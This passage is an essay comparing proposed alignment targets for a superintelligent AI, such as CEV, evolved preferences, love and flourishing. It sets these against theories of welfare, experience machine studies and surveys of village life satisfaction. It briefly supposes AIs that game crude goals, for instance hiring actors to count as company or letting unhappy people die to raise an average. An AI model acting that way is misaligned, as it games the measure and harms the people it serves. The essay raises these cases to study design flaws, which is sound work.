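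Even an apparently plain item on a list can be hard to define. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that nobody could encode a longer list of goods, by the philosopher William Frankena, in a page of computer code, because many of its terms probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. If "company" were measured by headcount, for example, an AI could provide it by filling Ana's house with cheerful actors who had orders to like her. The AI's makers would also have to worry about anything they left off the list, since a powerful AI may sacrifice it to get more of the listed goods.

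### Human nature as the standard

The items on a list depend on which philosopher chooses them. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, thinks that biology can determine much of the choice. He finds CEV too loosely defined to rely on, since nobody knows whether the extrapolation would reach a single answer. He would have an AI use evolutionary psychology, the study of how evolution shaped behaviour, to learn what "human values" are.

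Dearnaley starts from the claim that evolution shaped animals' behaviour as much as their bodies. In social animals, this includes their feelings about how to treat each other. Humans therefore share evolved preferences about how things turn out, and he proposes that "human values" should mean these preferences. People like flowers, parks, seashores, temperatures around 75°F (24°C), truth, honesty and a certain amount of freedom. A person may also want all the money in every bank vault, but people have also evolved a sense of fairness that lets them live together despite such wants. He compares the AI to a beaver's dam, a tool that exists for the benefit of the animals that build it. He concludes that the AI should serve all humans equally because they are a social species with a sense of fairness.

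The AI would judge a future by how well it fitted these preferences, which rank only some outcomes. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but have little or no bearing on interpretations of quantum mechanics or on category theory, a branch of mathematics. Many different societies would fit them equally well, and Dearnaley regards the choice among these as open. He would have the AI treat survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one, and take great care to avoid irreversible choices that people might regret.

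The definition is short, but it doesn't specify what the good life contains. Dearnaley admits that much of current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. He expects that people and AIs would have to mostly complete the science before they knew in detail what humans value.

Evolved preferences also suffer from *mismatch*. Humans evolved mostly as hunter-gatherers in Africa, and their preferences fit that life better than modern life. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but now it gives people diabetes and heart disease. Dearnaley expects the AI to ask whether it should respect the taste and let people eat themselves to death, act on the tastes they would have if they had evolved with supermarkets, or invent a better weight-loss drug. He doesn't think evolutionary theory can answer this. He notes that societies usually let people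 do as they like when little is at stake and nag them when the stakes rise, and that most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. So where evolved wants do serious harm and there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more evolved", though perhaps extrapolating only a limited distance. This is a large concession to CEV, since modern life differs from the savannah in more and more ways.

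Dearnaley's AI would probably let Ana decide whether to leave her village to study category theory. Mismatch might seem to be a reason to keep her there, because the village is more like the small groups in which people evolved than a university town is. But evolved preferences also include a liking for truth and for some freedom, and they don't determine whether she should study category theory.

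A commenter under the post raises a more basic objection, that concern for all of humanity is "a late and strange development" and human nature also includes ambition, dominance and loyalty to "my tribe". An AI that takes its values from evolution may take these as well. Roko made a similar point in an earlier forum discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, saying that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that this too is an evolved value, which most of the participants would prefer to be rid of.

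Dearnaley replies that his definition covers only preferences that the great majority of people share, and doesn't settle cases where they disagree. He adds that in a world of eight billion people and several nuclear arsenals, it makes sense to treat all humans and their pets as the tribe, and that the old tendency to think of a tribe as a small band is now maladaptive. The commenter points out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

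Restricting the definition to shared preferences solves part of the problem. Two hostile tribes have the same disposition but want opposite outcomes, so the definition excludes their hostility, much as Yudkowsky expected opposing hatreds to cancel in CEV. The restriction doesn't protect a small, friendless minority whom nearly everyone else despises. For that, Dearnaley has to rely on his other point, about what it makes sense to think of tribalism today, which is a claim about what people would conclude on reflection. Another commenter calls the proposal continuous with CEV rather than an alternative to it, and Dearnaley more or less agrees.

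### An AI that loves people

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposes telling the AI to love humanity. He means the kind of love found between close friends and relatives, along with compassion for people in distress. He draws on psychological research in which people from several cultures consistently said that love involves trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. In one set of studies, people found it contradictory to say that someone loves another person but isn't invested in that person's well-being for her own sake. From this Prinzing predicts that a loving AI would care how Ana's life went for her sake. It would not always give her what she asked for, but it would be very reluctant to impose its own idea of a good life on her, because autonomy is part of well-being.

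Prinzing thinks this would be easier to carry out than CEV, because an AI can watch parents and friends who love each other and learn from them, imperfect as they are, whereas nobody has observed an extrapolated volition. The AI would also have to love everyone equally, so it wouldn't hurt one person to satisfy another's hatred. It could still act when people's wishes conflicted. For example, a hermit who wants a farming community based on barter and a hedge fund manager who wants a free market could each have a part of the planet.

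"Love" doesn't describe any particular life. Prinzing presents it as an indirect target, which leaves the AI to decide what loving people involves. He recognises that a loving AI with foolish views about well-being could do harm, as a religious zealot might by forcing someone to convert for the good of her soul. He expects a superintelligence to have better views. He also thinks theorists' disagreement about welfare matters little, because they mostly agree about which things are good for people and disagree about why.

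That agreement doesn't help with Ana's choice. Friendship, contentment, knowledge and accomplishment are all good for her by most accounts, but she has to give up some of one to get more of another. Some loving parents would buy her the train ticket and others would beg her to stay, so an AI that studied loving families would see many examples of both.

### A learned idea of flourishing

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a more mechanical way to make an AI care about how people's lives go. He has in mind future AI that learns roughly the way the brain does. Such a system would build a model of the world, and a separate part of the system would assign a positive or negative value to each of its thoughts.

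Byrnes's analogy is a person who becomes obsessed with the moon because somebody they idolise loves it. Their brain attaches a high value to the concept "moon", so anything involving the moon becomes attractive, from trading cards to astronaut training, and a villain's plan to blow it up becomes horrifying. Engineers could do the same to an AI with the concept "human flourishing", which it would have learned from human language. They might find the concept by recording which of the AI's artificial neurons were active when someone in a video said those words. They would have to check that they hadn't instead found the concept of a person saying the words. Then they would set the value of "human flourishing" extremely high, and the AI would judge its plans by how strongly they activated that concept.

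He chose flourishing over CEV because he can usually recognise flourishing in a description of a situation, but would have no idea whether the situation was a good match for CEV. He claims only that the plan might plausibly lead to a future much better than today's world. The concept of flourishing is a "not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations", and he can't predict what an AI would do with it. The AI might stop people from becoming transhuman, since transhuman life wouldn't look much like *human* flourishing. As the AI learned more, it might also find that the associations no longer went together, and it would somehow have to decide which of them it cared about.

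Even for Ana, more than one kind of life could count as flourishing. A contented woman among lifelong friends looks like a case of it, and so does a mathematician absorbed in a proof. The AI would favour whichever life more closely matched the idea of flourishing it had learned from films and books. Its makers therefore couldn't describe the resulting life in advance, even though they could state the goal in two words.

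### As much as possible, or enough for everyone

Whatever the AI measures, its makers still have to tell it what to do with the results. Prinzing notes that "promote well-being" could mean raising the total, raising the lowest individual level, raising the highest, or getting people to some threshold.

Let wᵢ(*x*) be the score of person *i* in outcome *x*, and suppose there are *n* people. An AI that maximises the total chooses the outcome that makes

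w₁(*x*) + w₂(*x*) + … + wₙ(*x*)

as large as possible. More is always better, and one person's gain can make up for another's loss. An AI with a threshold *t* instead looks for an outcome in which

wᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t* for every person *i*.

The target is for everyone to have enough. One person's surplus doesn't make up for another's shortfall, and once everyone has enough, the AI has nothing more to do.

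Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their lives 8, while Clara, who is ill, rates hers 3. The AI can fund only one of two projects. Weekly festivals would raise Ana and Ben to 10 and leave Clara at 3, for a total of 23. Treatment would raise Clara to 6 and leave the others at 8, for a total of 22. An AI that maximises the total would fund the festivals, while one that tries to bring everyone up to a threshold of 6 would treat Clara. An AI that maximises the average has an even worse option, since Clara's death would raise the average from 6.3 to 8. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine with this goal might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

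In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard considers having the AI raise the lowest score, an idea he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice. This AI would also treat Clara, but if nothing could console her, it might keep trying forever and never help anyone else. Hibbard's compromise is to put each score through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as *f*(*u*) = *u*(3 − *u*)/2 for scores between 0 and 1, and to maximise the average of the results. Raising someone from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.125 to her result, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The AI would usually help the worse-off person first, but because it would still be maximising, it would always have a reason to do more to someone who was already content.

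Thresholds raise difficulties too. The AI needs a rule for what to do when it can't get everyone to the threshold. It also can never be certain that everyone will stay there, so its makers have to tell it how much certainty is enough. If they instead tell it to make staying there as likely as possible, it again has a quantity to maximise, and it might surround the village with ever more elaborate defences to remove the last tiny risk.

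### A specification to test

The specification below is an attempt to put these lessons together. The numbers are invented. The AI scores each living person from 0 to 10 on five conditions, and the threshold on every scale is 6. For Ana, a score of 6 means the following:

- **Safety:** Her risk of dying within the year from violence, accident, or lack of food, water or shelter is no more than 1 in 10,000.
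- **Health:** She has no treatable illness or injury that keeps her from ordinary activities. Death from old age doesn't count as a failure.
- **Contentment:** Her sincere ratings of her life average at least 6 over the year.
- **Company:** She regularly spends time with at least three people who know her well and would help her in trouble. They must be real people, and the AI must not have bribed or altered them.
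- **Control:** She decides where she lives, how she spends her days and whom she sees, and nobody stops her from moving away.

If cᵢₖ(*x*) is person *i*'s score on condition *k*, the target is

cᵢₖ(*x*) ≥ 6 for every person *i* and every condition *k*.

When the AI can't achieve this for everyone, it squares the number of points by which each score falls short of 6 and minimises the sum of the squares. Someone 4 points short adds 16 to the sum and someone 1 point short adds 1, so the AI gives priority to the worst off. If one person is beyond help, it can still reduce the sum by helping others. It stops working on a condition once there is a 99% chance that the person's score will stay at 6 or above for the next year.

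The AI may not kill or deceive anyone, tamper with the measurements, or change a person's brain or body unless that person has asked for the change and understands what it involves. If the AI could have prevented someone's death, that person counts as 0 on all five conditions. The AI gets no credit for creating people who are easy to satisfy, but everyone counts from birth. Parents give the ratings for young children.

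This target is much longer than "safe, healthy and among friends", and the AI would need to understand people well to apply words like "sincere" and "deceive". But it fits on a page, and a careful observer could check whether Ana's life meets it without predicting what she would want on reflection. Unlike Nussbaum's list, it mostly requires that people have the things listed, not just the opportunity to have them. A contented hermit would therefore fall short on company, and the AI would keep introducing him to his neighbours, although it couldn't force him to see them.

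Ana's scores of 8 and 7 are both above the threshold for contentment, so the AI has no reason to encourage or discourage her move. If she moves to a mathematics department where she knows nobody, her score for company drops below 6, and the AI starts looking for people she might like.

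## Which target comes closer to what is good for a person?

Ana stays in her village if the AI aims at a simple pleasant life, and leaves if it aims at idealised preferences. Which outcome is better for her depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and the three main theories of welfare have different implications for her.

The table assumes that Ana's ratings roughly match how her days would feel. Most of her days in the village would be pleasant. She would have some thrilling days as a mathematician, but also more days of frustration and loneliness.

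| Theory | If Ana stays | If Ana leaves | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her days are mostly pleasant, and friends help her through the bad ones. | She enjoys the work intensely when it goes well, but is lonely and frustrated more often. | Staying, if her days there really do feel better |
| Preference theory (actual wants) | She has the life she wants now. | She gives it up for a life she doesn't yet want. | Staying |
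| Preference theory (informed wants) | She misses a life she would prefer if she knew more about it. | She gets that life, and benefits once she has come to want it. | Leaving |
| Objective-list theory | She has lifelong friendships but never develops her talent. | She gains knowledge and develops her abilities, but sees little of her old friends. | Depends on the list and the weights |

Objective-list theorists disagree about Ana partly because they have different lists. Derek Parfit's examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) include rational activity, knowledge and the development of one's abilities, all of which favour mathematics. The legal philosopher John Finnis put both knowledge and friendship on his list in 1980, and held that such basic goods cannot be compared on a common scale. On his view, Ana could reasonably choose either life, and there may be no fact about which is better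 for her.

Many social scientists would just compare her two ratings and conclude that she should stay. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a Happier Lives Institute working paper, argues that theories which equate welfare with life satisfaction are a kind of preference theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. If that is right, Ana's ratings are puzzling, because on reflection she would prefer the life she would rate lower. Most likely, her standards would change. In the village she asks whether she has good friends and a sound roof. Among mathematicians she might compare herself with colleagues who prove better theorems. If so, the drop from 8 to 7 could reflect higher expectations rather than a worse life.

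### Nozick's experience machine

Hedonism gives the strongest reason to leave a contented person where she is, so it matters whether Nozick's experience machine refutes it. In his 1989 version, people who enter the machine forget having plugged in, so everything feels real. Anyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Applied to Ana, the argument runs:

1. If Ana's welfare consists only in how her life feels from the inside, then whichever life feels better is better for her.
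2. Life in the machine would feel better than any real life open to her.
3. Life in the machine would not be better for her.
4. So her welfare does not consist only in how her life feels.

The argument is valid. The first premise more or less restates hedonism, and the second is true by stipulation, so a hedonist has to reject the third. The evidence for the third premise is that most people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick thought this was because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they were, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world.

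*The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that reality isn't necessarily good for people just because most of them value it. Most people also value wealth, and that doesn't show that wealth is good for them. People's refusals to enter the machine count against hedonism only if the best explanation of them is that contact with reality makes a life go better.

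Hedonists argue instead that people refuse Nozick's machine because they prefer to keep the life they already have. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing this by reversing the story, so that people learn they are already in a machine and must decide whether to leave. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should want to leave this one.

### What people choose when researchers change the story

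The philosopher Felipe De Brigard put the reversed question to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave the machine, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the 13% as if it were the result for the reversed question in general, but it comes from the prison version alone, in which three of the 24 students chose to leave.

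De Brigard concluded that people are attached to their present lives, whether real or virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that aversion to risk may also play a part. However, the experiment was small, and he didn't ask any of his students about Nozick's original machine, so the comparison depends on other people's data. The reversal also replaces one bias with another. If people are attached to the lives they have, they will want to stay in the machine once they are told they live in it.

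Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality in Nozick's case. Weijers then gave 77 students a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose between the machine and reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Asked which would be best for Boris himself, 55% of the students chose the machine.

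Weijers also tested versions in between, and his slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) break the rise of about 40 percentage points into steps. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself adds 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality adds another 12. Attachment to the status quo therefore explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points, depending on how much it contributes to the effect of choosing for a stranger.

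Some of that attachment may be sensible. Basil Smith argues that people want to keep their existing relationships, and that this could be a good reason to stay where they are. When Weijers offered a machine to 140 American adults online, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of that group said they should accept. Much of what people value about reality seems to be the people in it, which fits the simple-life target, since that target includes company.

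In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), only 29% of participants said they would enter the experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% a pill that improved their overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill tests something else. People who take it still see the world as it is, and all they give up is having feelings that suit their situation. The preference for the pill over the machine gives the hedonist little support, since it is what one would expect from people who like pleasure but also want to stay in touch with the world.

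In Boris's story the machine also offers far more pleasure than reality. Someone could choose the machine for him and still believe that reality is good for people, just not good enough to outweigh the lost pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by giving 81 people a version in which both lives are equally happy. Seventy-three chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

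The Internet Encyclopedia criticises this study because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This flaw is limited, because participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious objection is that choosing the real life means giving up nothing, so even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case hedonism is false.

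The experiments show that Nozick's argument is weaker than philosophers used to think, but they do not refute it. Many people seem to believe that contact with reality is good for a person and would still give it up for enough pleasure.

This objection applies to a superintelligence that maximises pleasure, but not directly to the simple-life target, which requires Ana's friends to be real and forbids the AI to deceive her. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pure pleasure. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future to aim for, although some of the others may have been making a moral judgement rather than one about welfare.

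The idealised-preference target is more vulnerable to the experience machine objection than it seems. Most people want to live in the real world, so the preference theory implies that plugging them in would be bad for them. But a minority would like to plug in. If they still wanted to after reflection, an AI with this target would plug them in, and the informed preference theory implies that they would be better off.

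### Wants that do a person no good

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured, but they never meet again and he forgets about the encounter. Much later, the stranger recovers. On an unrestricted preference theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better because it fulfils one of his preferences, which is hard to believe.

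Parfit suggested counting only wants about one's own life. On this view, if Ana would, on reflection, want some famous conjecture settled, an AI could settle it overnight and do her no good. If she would want to settle it herself, the AI has to help her become a mathematician.

Chris Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) suggests a different restriction, under which a person benefits only when she wants something and at the same time believes she has it. Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's cure because he has forgotten the stranger and never learns of the cure. But a false belief is then as good as a true one, so an experience machine could give Ana everything the theory counts as good. Heathwood accepts this similarity to hedonism and argues that the best versions of the two theories are equivalent.

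Some informed wants are about a person's own life and still do her no good. Suppose Ana, with all the relevant facts in mind, would want to spend ten exhausting years nursing her father. This may be admirable, but if whatever she most wants on reflection is best for her, she can't be making a sacrifice. Mark Overvold raised this problem in 1980 for theories like Brandt's, which imply that well-informed people can never knowingly sacrifice their own interests. Excluding wants about other people doesn't solve the problem, because Ana wants to nurse him herself.

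On Stephen Darwall's account in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Ana's welfare is what someone who cared about her should want for her sake. This seems right in her case, since a friend might admire Ana's decision and still wish for her sake that her father didn't need so much care. But the account departs from the idea that Ana's own wants determine what is good for her.

Another problem is that wants can be easy to create and satisfy. Parfit imagined someone who offers to make you addicted to a drug and give you a lifetime's supply. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, but the desire would become painful only if you had to wait more than an hour. If welfare were the sum of satisfied wants, the daily injection would make your life better. Parfit replied that the theory should consider what you want for your life as a whole, and hardly anyone wants to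 live like this. The idealised-preference target is protected in the same way, as long as the AI consults people before it offers them the drug.

Worthless desires, like the desire of Rawls's mathematician to count blades of grass, are harder to deal with. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Heathwood replies that people confuse how well a life goes for someone with other ways in which a life can be good. If the mathematician is absorbed in her counting and regrets nothing, we may think she has wasted her talent without thinking she is badly off. A hedonist can say much the same if the mathematician enjoys counting.

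An objective-list theorist will answer that the grass-counter is missing out on a great deal, including the mathematics she could have done. A parent would surely hope for a better life than this for a newborn child, and not only because the child might otherwise be useful to society. Heathwood's reply gives us good reason not to call the grass-counter miserable, but it doesn't show that her life is as good for her as any other she could have had.

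AI researchers have raised related doubts about preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods of training language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

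Idealisation would answer some of these criticisms, because it starts from each person separately and allows her to change her mind. It doesn't help in the cases of Ana's father and the grass, where the person already has all the facts.

### Contentment with too little

The main worry about contentment is that it may rest on adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster compares people with such preferences to the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, because the fox doesn't choose his new attitude or notice where it came from.

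Amartya Sen often cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were a badly deprived group. Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Then they began to demand better conditions.

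A hedonist can reply that the fact that these women didn't complain doesn't mean they were enjoying themselves. Malnutrition makes people tired and sick and shortens their lives, whatever they report on a questionnaire. Treating the women would make their lives more pleasant, so a hedonist has good reason to do it.

This reply doesn't cover someone who has adapted completely and feels as good as a freer or richer person would. The hedonist has to say that she is no worse off, and that any wrong other people have done her is an injustice rather than a loss of welfare. That is plausible for someone who has adapted to a low wage, but much less so for someone who has spent forty years cheerfully obeying a husband who never let her learn to read.

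Both alignment targets do better than maximising contentment. The simple-life target has separate thresholds for health and control, so an uncomplaining widow with untreated malaria still falls short, as does the cheerful wife if her husband stops her from going where she likes. The idealised-preference target asks what these women would want if they knew about clean water or could read. It works less well if information wouldn't change their deference.

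Ana's situation is different because she is free to leave. Elster argued that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, her preference can't be a mere adjustment to necessity. Ana doesn't know what a career in mathematics would be like, but she hasn't talked herself out of one she couldn't have. The literature on adaptive preferences therefore gives the AI a weaker reason to worry about her than about the women in Andhra Pradesh. The AI might still tell her about mathematics, but not knowing what one career among thousands is like is a normal part of a good life.

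### Mill's judges and Crisp's oyster

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist, but he didn't think all pleasures were equally valuable. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if almost everyone who knows both well clearly prefers it, even when it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. This is why he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

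Mill's higher pleasures include those of the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments as well as the intellect, so he would have to count deep friendship among them. His contrast between Socrates and the fool therefore does not fit Ana the mathematician and Ana the villager well. He would let people who have known both close communities and absorbing intellectual work judge between the two lives, and some of those people return to their communities.

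Hedonists who follow Bentham usually reply that Mill's test is either unnecessary or not hedonistic. If the judges prefer philosophy because they enjoy it more, the amount of pleasure already explains their choice. If they prefer it even though they enjoy it less, they must care about something besides pleasure. Mill could answer that pleasures differ in kind as well as amount, as flavours do, but then he has to explain why a better kind of pleasure is better for someone if it isn't more pleasant.

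Roger Crisp (1997) tests the same issue with an angel who offers a soul a choice of two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular, and dies at 77. The other is that of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

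If Haydn's life contains *h* units of pleasure a year on average and the oyster's contains *e*, the oyster's total becomes larger once it lives for more than

77 × *h* / *e* years.

Even if Haydn enjoys himself a thousand times as much, the oyster will have had more pleasure in total after 77,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time has to recommend the oyster's life, and most people find that absurd.

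The hedonist can accept the result and explain the reaction away. Nobody can really imagine 77,000 years, and people who try tend to imagine being bored, which the oyster never is. Or he can deny that pleasures add up in this way, and agree with Mill that no amount of mild bliss is worth Haydn's enjoyment of his music. The second reply gives the more believable answer about the oyster, but it makes hedonism less useful for comparing Ana's two lives, because adding up her pleasant days may no longer show which is better.

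The example is a warning against having an AI provide only contentment for as long as possible. In her village, Ana has people to love and quarrel with and decisions to make, so her life is very different from a warm bath. But the simple-life target sets only a minimum, and an AI could meet it by giving her a much blander life.

### How professional philosophers divide

In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, just under 970 philosophers answered a question about welfare. About 53% accepted or leaned towards the objective-list theory, 19% towards the preference theory, and 13% towards hedonism or related views on which only experience matters. Another 20% gave another answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could choose more than one theory.

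More than 1,600 philosophers answered the question about the experience machine, and the large majority mentioned earlier would stay out. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems, because the survey asked whether they would enter, and a hedonist with children might refuse for their sake. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers are not immune to the biases that affect other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers in his study who chose reality had misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of the laypeople who did. One participant wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside.

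Even deferring to the profession wouldn't settle what the AI should do about Ana. What the most popular theory implies for her depends on how much weight knowledge and friendship get, and the survey didn't cover that.

### Where the choice of theory matters

The choice of theory hardly matters for people who are badly off. Clara is ill and rates her life a 3. Treatment would make her feel better, she wants it, and it would restore her health, which is on many objective lists. Both targets lead the AI to treat her.

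The targets disagree about Ben, who rates his life 8. Suppose he has never touched a cello but would love playing it, and could take lessons without giving up anything he cares about. An AI with the simple-life target has no reason to suggest lessons, because all his scores are above 6. An AI with the idealised-preference target would find him a teacher. Ben would enjoy his days more, have something he would want on reflection, and develop an ability, so he would be better off on all three theories of welfare. Raising the thresholds would help, but wherever the AI's makers set them, the AI would still pass up some improvements that would leave nobody worse off. This is a weakness of the simple-life target whichever theory of welfare is correct.

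In cases of self-sacrifice, the idealised-preference target is usually worse for the person. If Clara recovers and would want, on reflection, to spend her life nursing people with a dangerous infection, an AI with this target helps her do it, and she will probably suffer more and die younger. This is an obvious gain for her only under a preference theory that counts her wish to help others as part of her own good. Most people would still want the AI to help her, but for the patients' sake or out of respect for her decision.

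Which of Ana's two lives is better for her depends on the theory of well-being, because each has something the other lacks. A hedonist could settle the question with evidence about how people in villages like Ana's feel from day to day and whether those who leave feel any worse.

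## How happy are people in close-knit communities, and do people choose what makes them happiest?

Researchers have asked people in places somewhat like Ana's village how satisfied they are with their lives. They have much less evidence about how these people feel from hour to hour, which is what a hedonist would want to know, and very little about people who left. The answers about satisfaction still matter for the simple-life target, which would lose most of its appeal if people in small communities were miserable.

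### Villages with little money

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2,966 face-to-face interviews at 19 rural sites in 18 countries. The communities live mostly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of the households received any cash during the study. Interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala.

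These are high scores for poor places. In the Gallup World Poll, the usual source for international comparisons, only countries with a GDP of more than $40,000 per person average above 7. Most of the 19 sites had estimated incomes below $1,000.

The comparison is biased in the villages' favour, however, because Gallup asks a different question. It asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. In countries where people have recently answered both questions, life satisfaction averages about 1 point higher than the ladder score, and the gap tends to be larger in poor countries. Subtracting 1 point would lower the villages' average to 5.8. No country with a GDP below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 on the ladder, so the typical village might score only slightly higher than the poor countries, or no higher at all. The Guatemalan farmers,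 at 7.6, would still be level with some of the richest countries in the world.

Household wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals, while a model that also included their village explained about 35%. Galbraith and colleagues didn't measure what made some villages so much more satisfied than others. In a press release from McGill University, Barrington-Leigh emphasises people's relationships with each other and with other living things. That is plausible, but living in a small rural community evidently isn't enough, because the farmers in Chiredzi do and they scored 5.1.

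Smaller studies are similarly mixed. *Happy without money* compares communities in two countries and reports that life satisfaction was highest where people used money least, and comparable there to levels in rich countries. *Happy just because* reports averages only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies. Many of the satisfied people in that study couldn't explain why in any detail.

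### The Amish, the Maasai and the Inughuit

The Amish are a closer match for Ana because they live in a rich country and turn down much of what it offers. In 2005 the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener published a study of 52 Amish people in Illinois, 127 Maasai herders in Kenya and 179 Inughuit in the far north of Greenland. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, life satisfaction averaged 4.4 among the Amish, 5.0 among the Inughuit and 5.4 among the Maasai.

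Another set of figures comes from a table that Diener published with Martin Seligman in 2004, reprinted in Common Dreams' *Life Satisfaction for Various Groups* (2011). The Amish of Pennsylvania score 5.8, the same as the richest Americans on the *Forbes* list, while the Amish of Illinois score 4.9. In Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* (2018), Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the figures and gave up. He found no published source for the Pennsylvania result. He also couldn't trace a figure behind the opposite claim, that students in only one of 31 nations, Kenya, were less satisfied than the Amish.

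Part of the discrepancy may come from the wording. The 2004 table uses one statement, "You are satisfied with your life", while the 2005 study uses five, including one that the conditions of one's life are excellent. Someone taught from childhood that pride is a sin might agree that they are satisfied but be unwilling to call their conditions excellent. All three groups score lower on the five statements than on the one.

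Converted to a score out of 10, the Illinois Amish average 5.7 on the five statements and 6.5 on the single one. An AI whose threshold for contentment is 6 would therefore intervene in the average Amish adult's life only if it used the five statements.

The 2005 study also has some of the evidence a hedonist would want. All 52 Amish participants reported feeling pleasant emotions more often than unpleasant ones, although only 61% were above neutral on life satisfaction. They rated their friendships 6.1 and their food 6.4, but themselves only 4.2, which fits the explanation that humility lowers their overall ratings. In Greenland, the researchers asked 22 people at random moments during the day what they were feeling, and for 95% of them, pleasant feelings outweighed unpleasant ones on average. The samples are tiny, and the researchers found many of the Amish participants through personal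 introductions, but the results suggest that these people's days were mostly pleasant.

### Company in larger societies

Large surveys have found that people outside villages also tend to be more satisfied with their lives when they have more company. The *World Happiness Report 2025* chapter on shared meals, which uses data from 142 countries, found that people who ate with others more often were more satisfied with their lives. The number of meals they shared predicted their satisfaction about as well as their income did. In 2023, about one in four Americans had eaten every meal alone the previous day, an increase of 53% since 2003.

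The Global Flourishing Study covers about 200,000 people in 22 countries and combines ratings of happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. In the first results, which Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan, which is far richer, had the lowest.

This evidence suggests that a target that includes company as a condition covers something important in cities as well as villages. It doesn't prove that company makes people happy, because cheerful people presumably get more invitations to dinner, and lonely people may be unhappy because they are ill or out of work.

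### Who is missing from the averages

A village's average covers only the people who still live there. Suppose 100 people grow up in a village, and 80 rate their lives 7.5 while 20 rate theirs 4. The average is 6.8. If the 20 leave, it rises to 7.5, although nobody has become happier. Galbraith and colleagues also interviewed only heads of households, meaning people with the authority to decide how the household uses its labour and resources, so a daughter who hated the village but had no such authority would not have been in the sample.

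People in different places may also use the scale differently, just as Ana's standards might change if she moved. Galbraith and colleagues checked whether their interviewers' methods affected the answers. The four sites where interviewers gave examples of satisfying and unsatisfying experiences averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the other fifteen. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few sites the test could easily miss a real effect.

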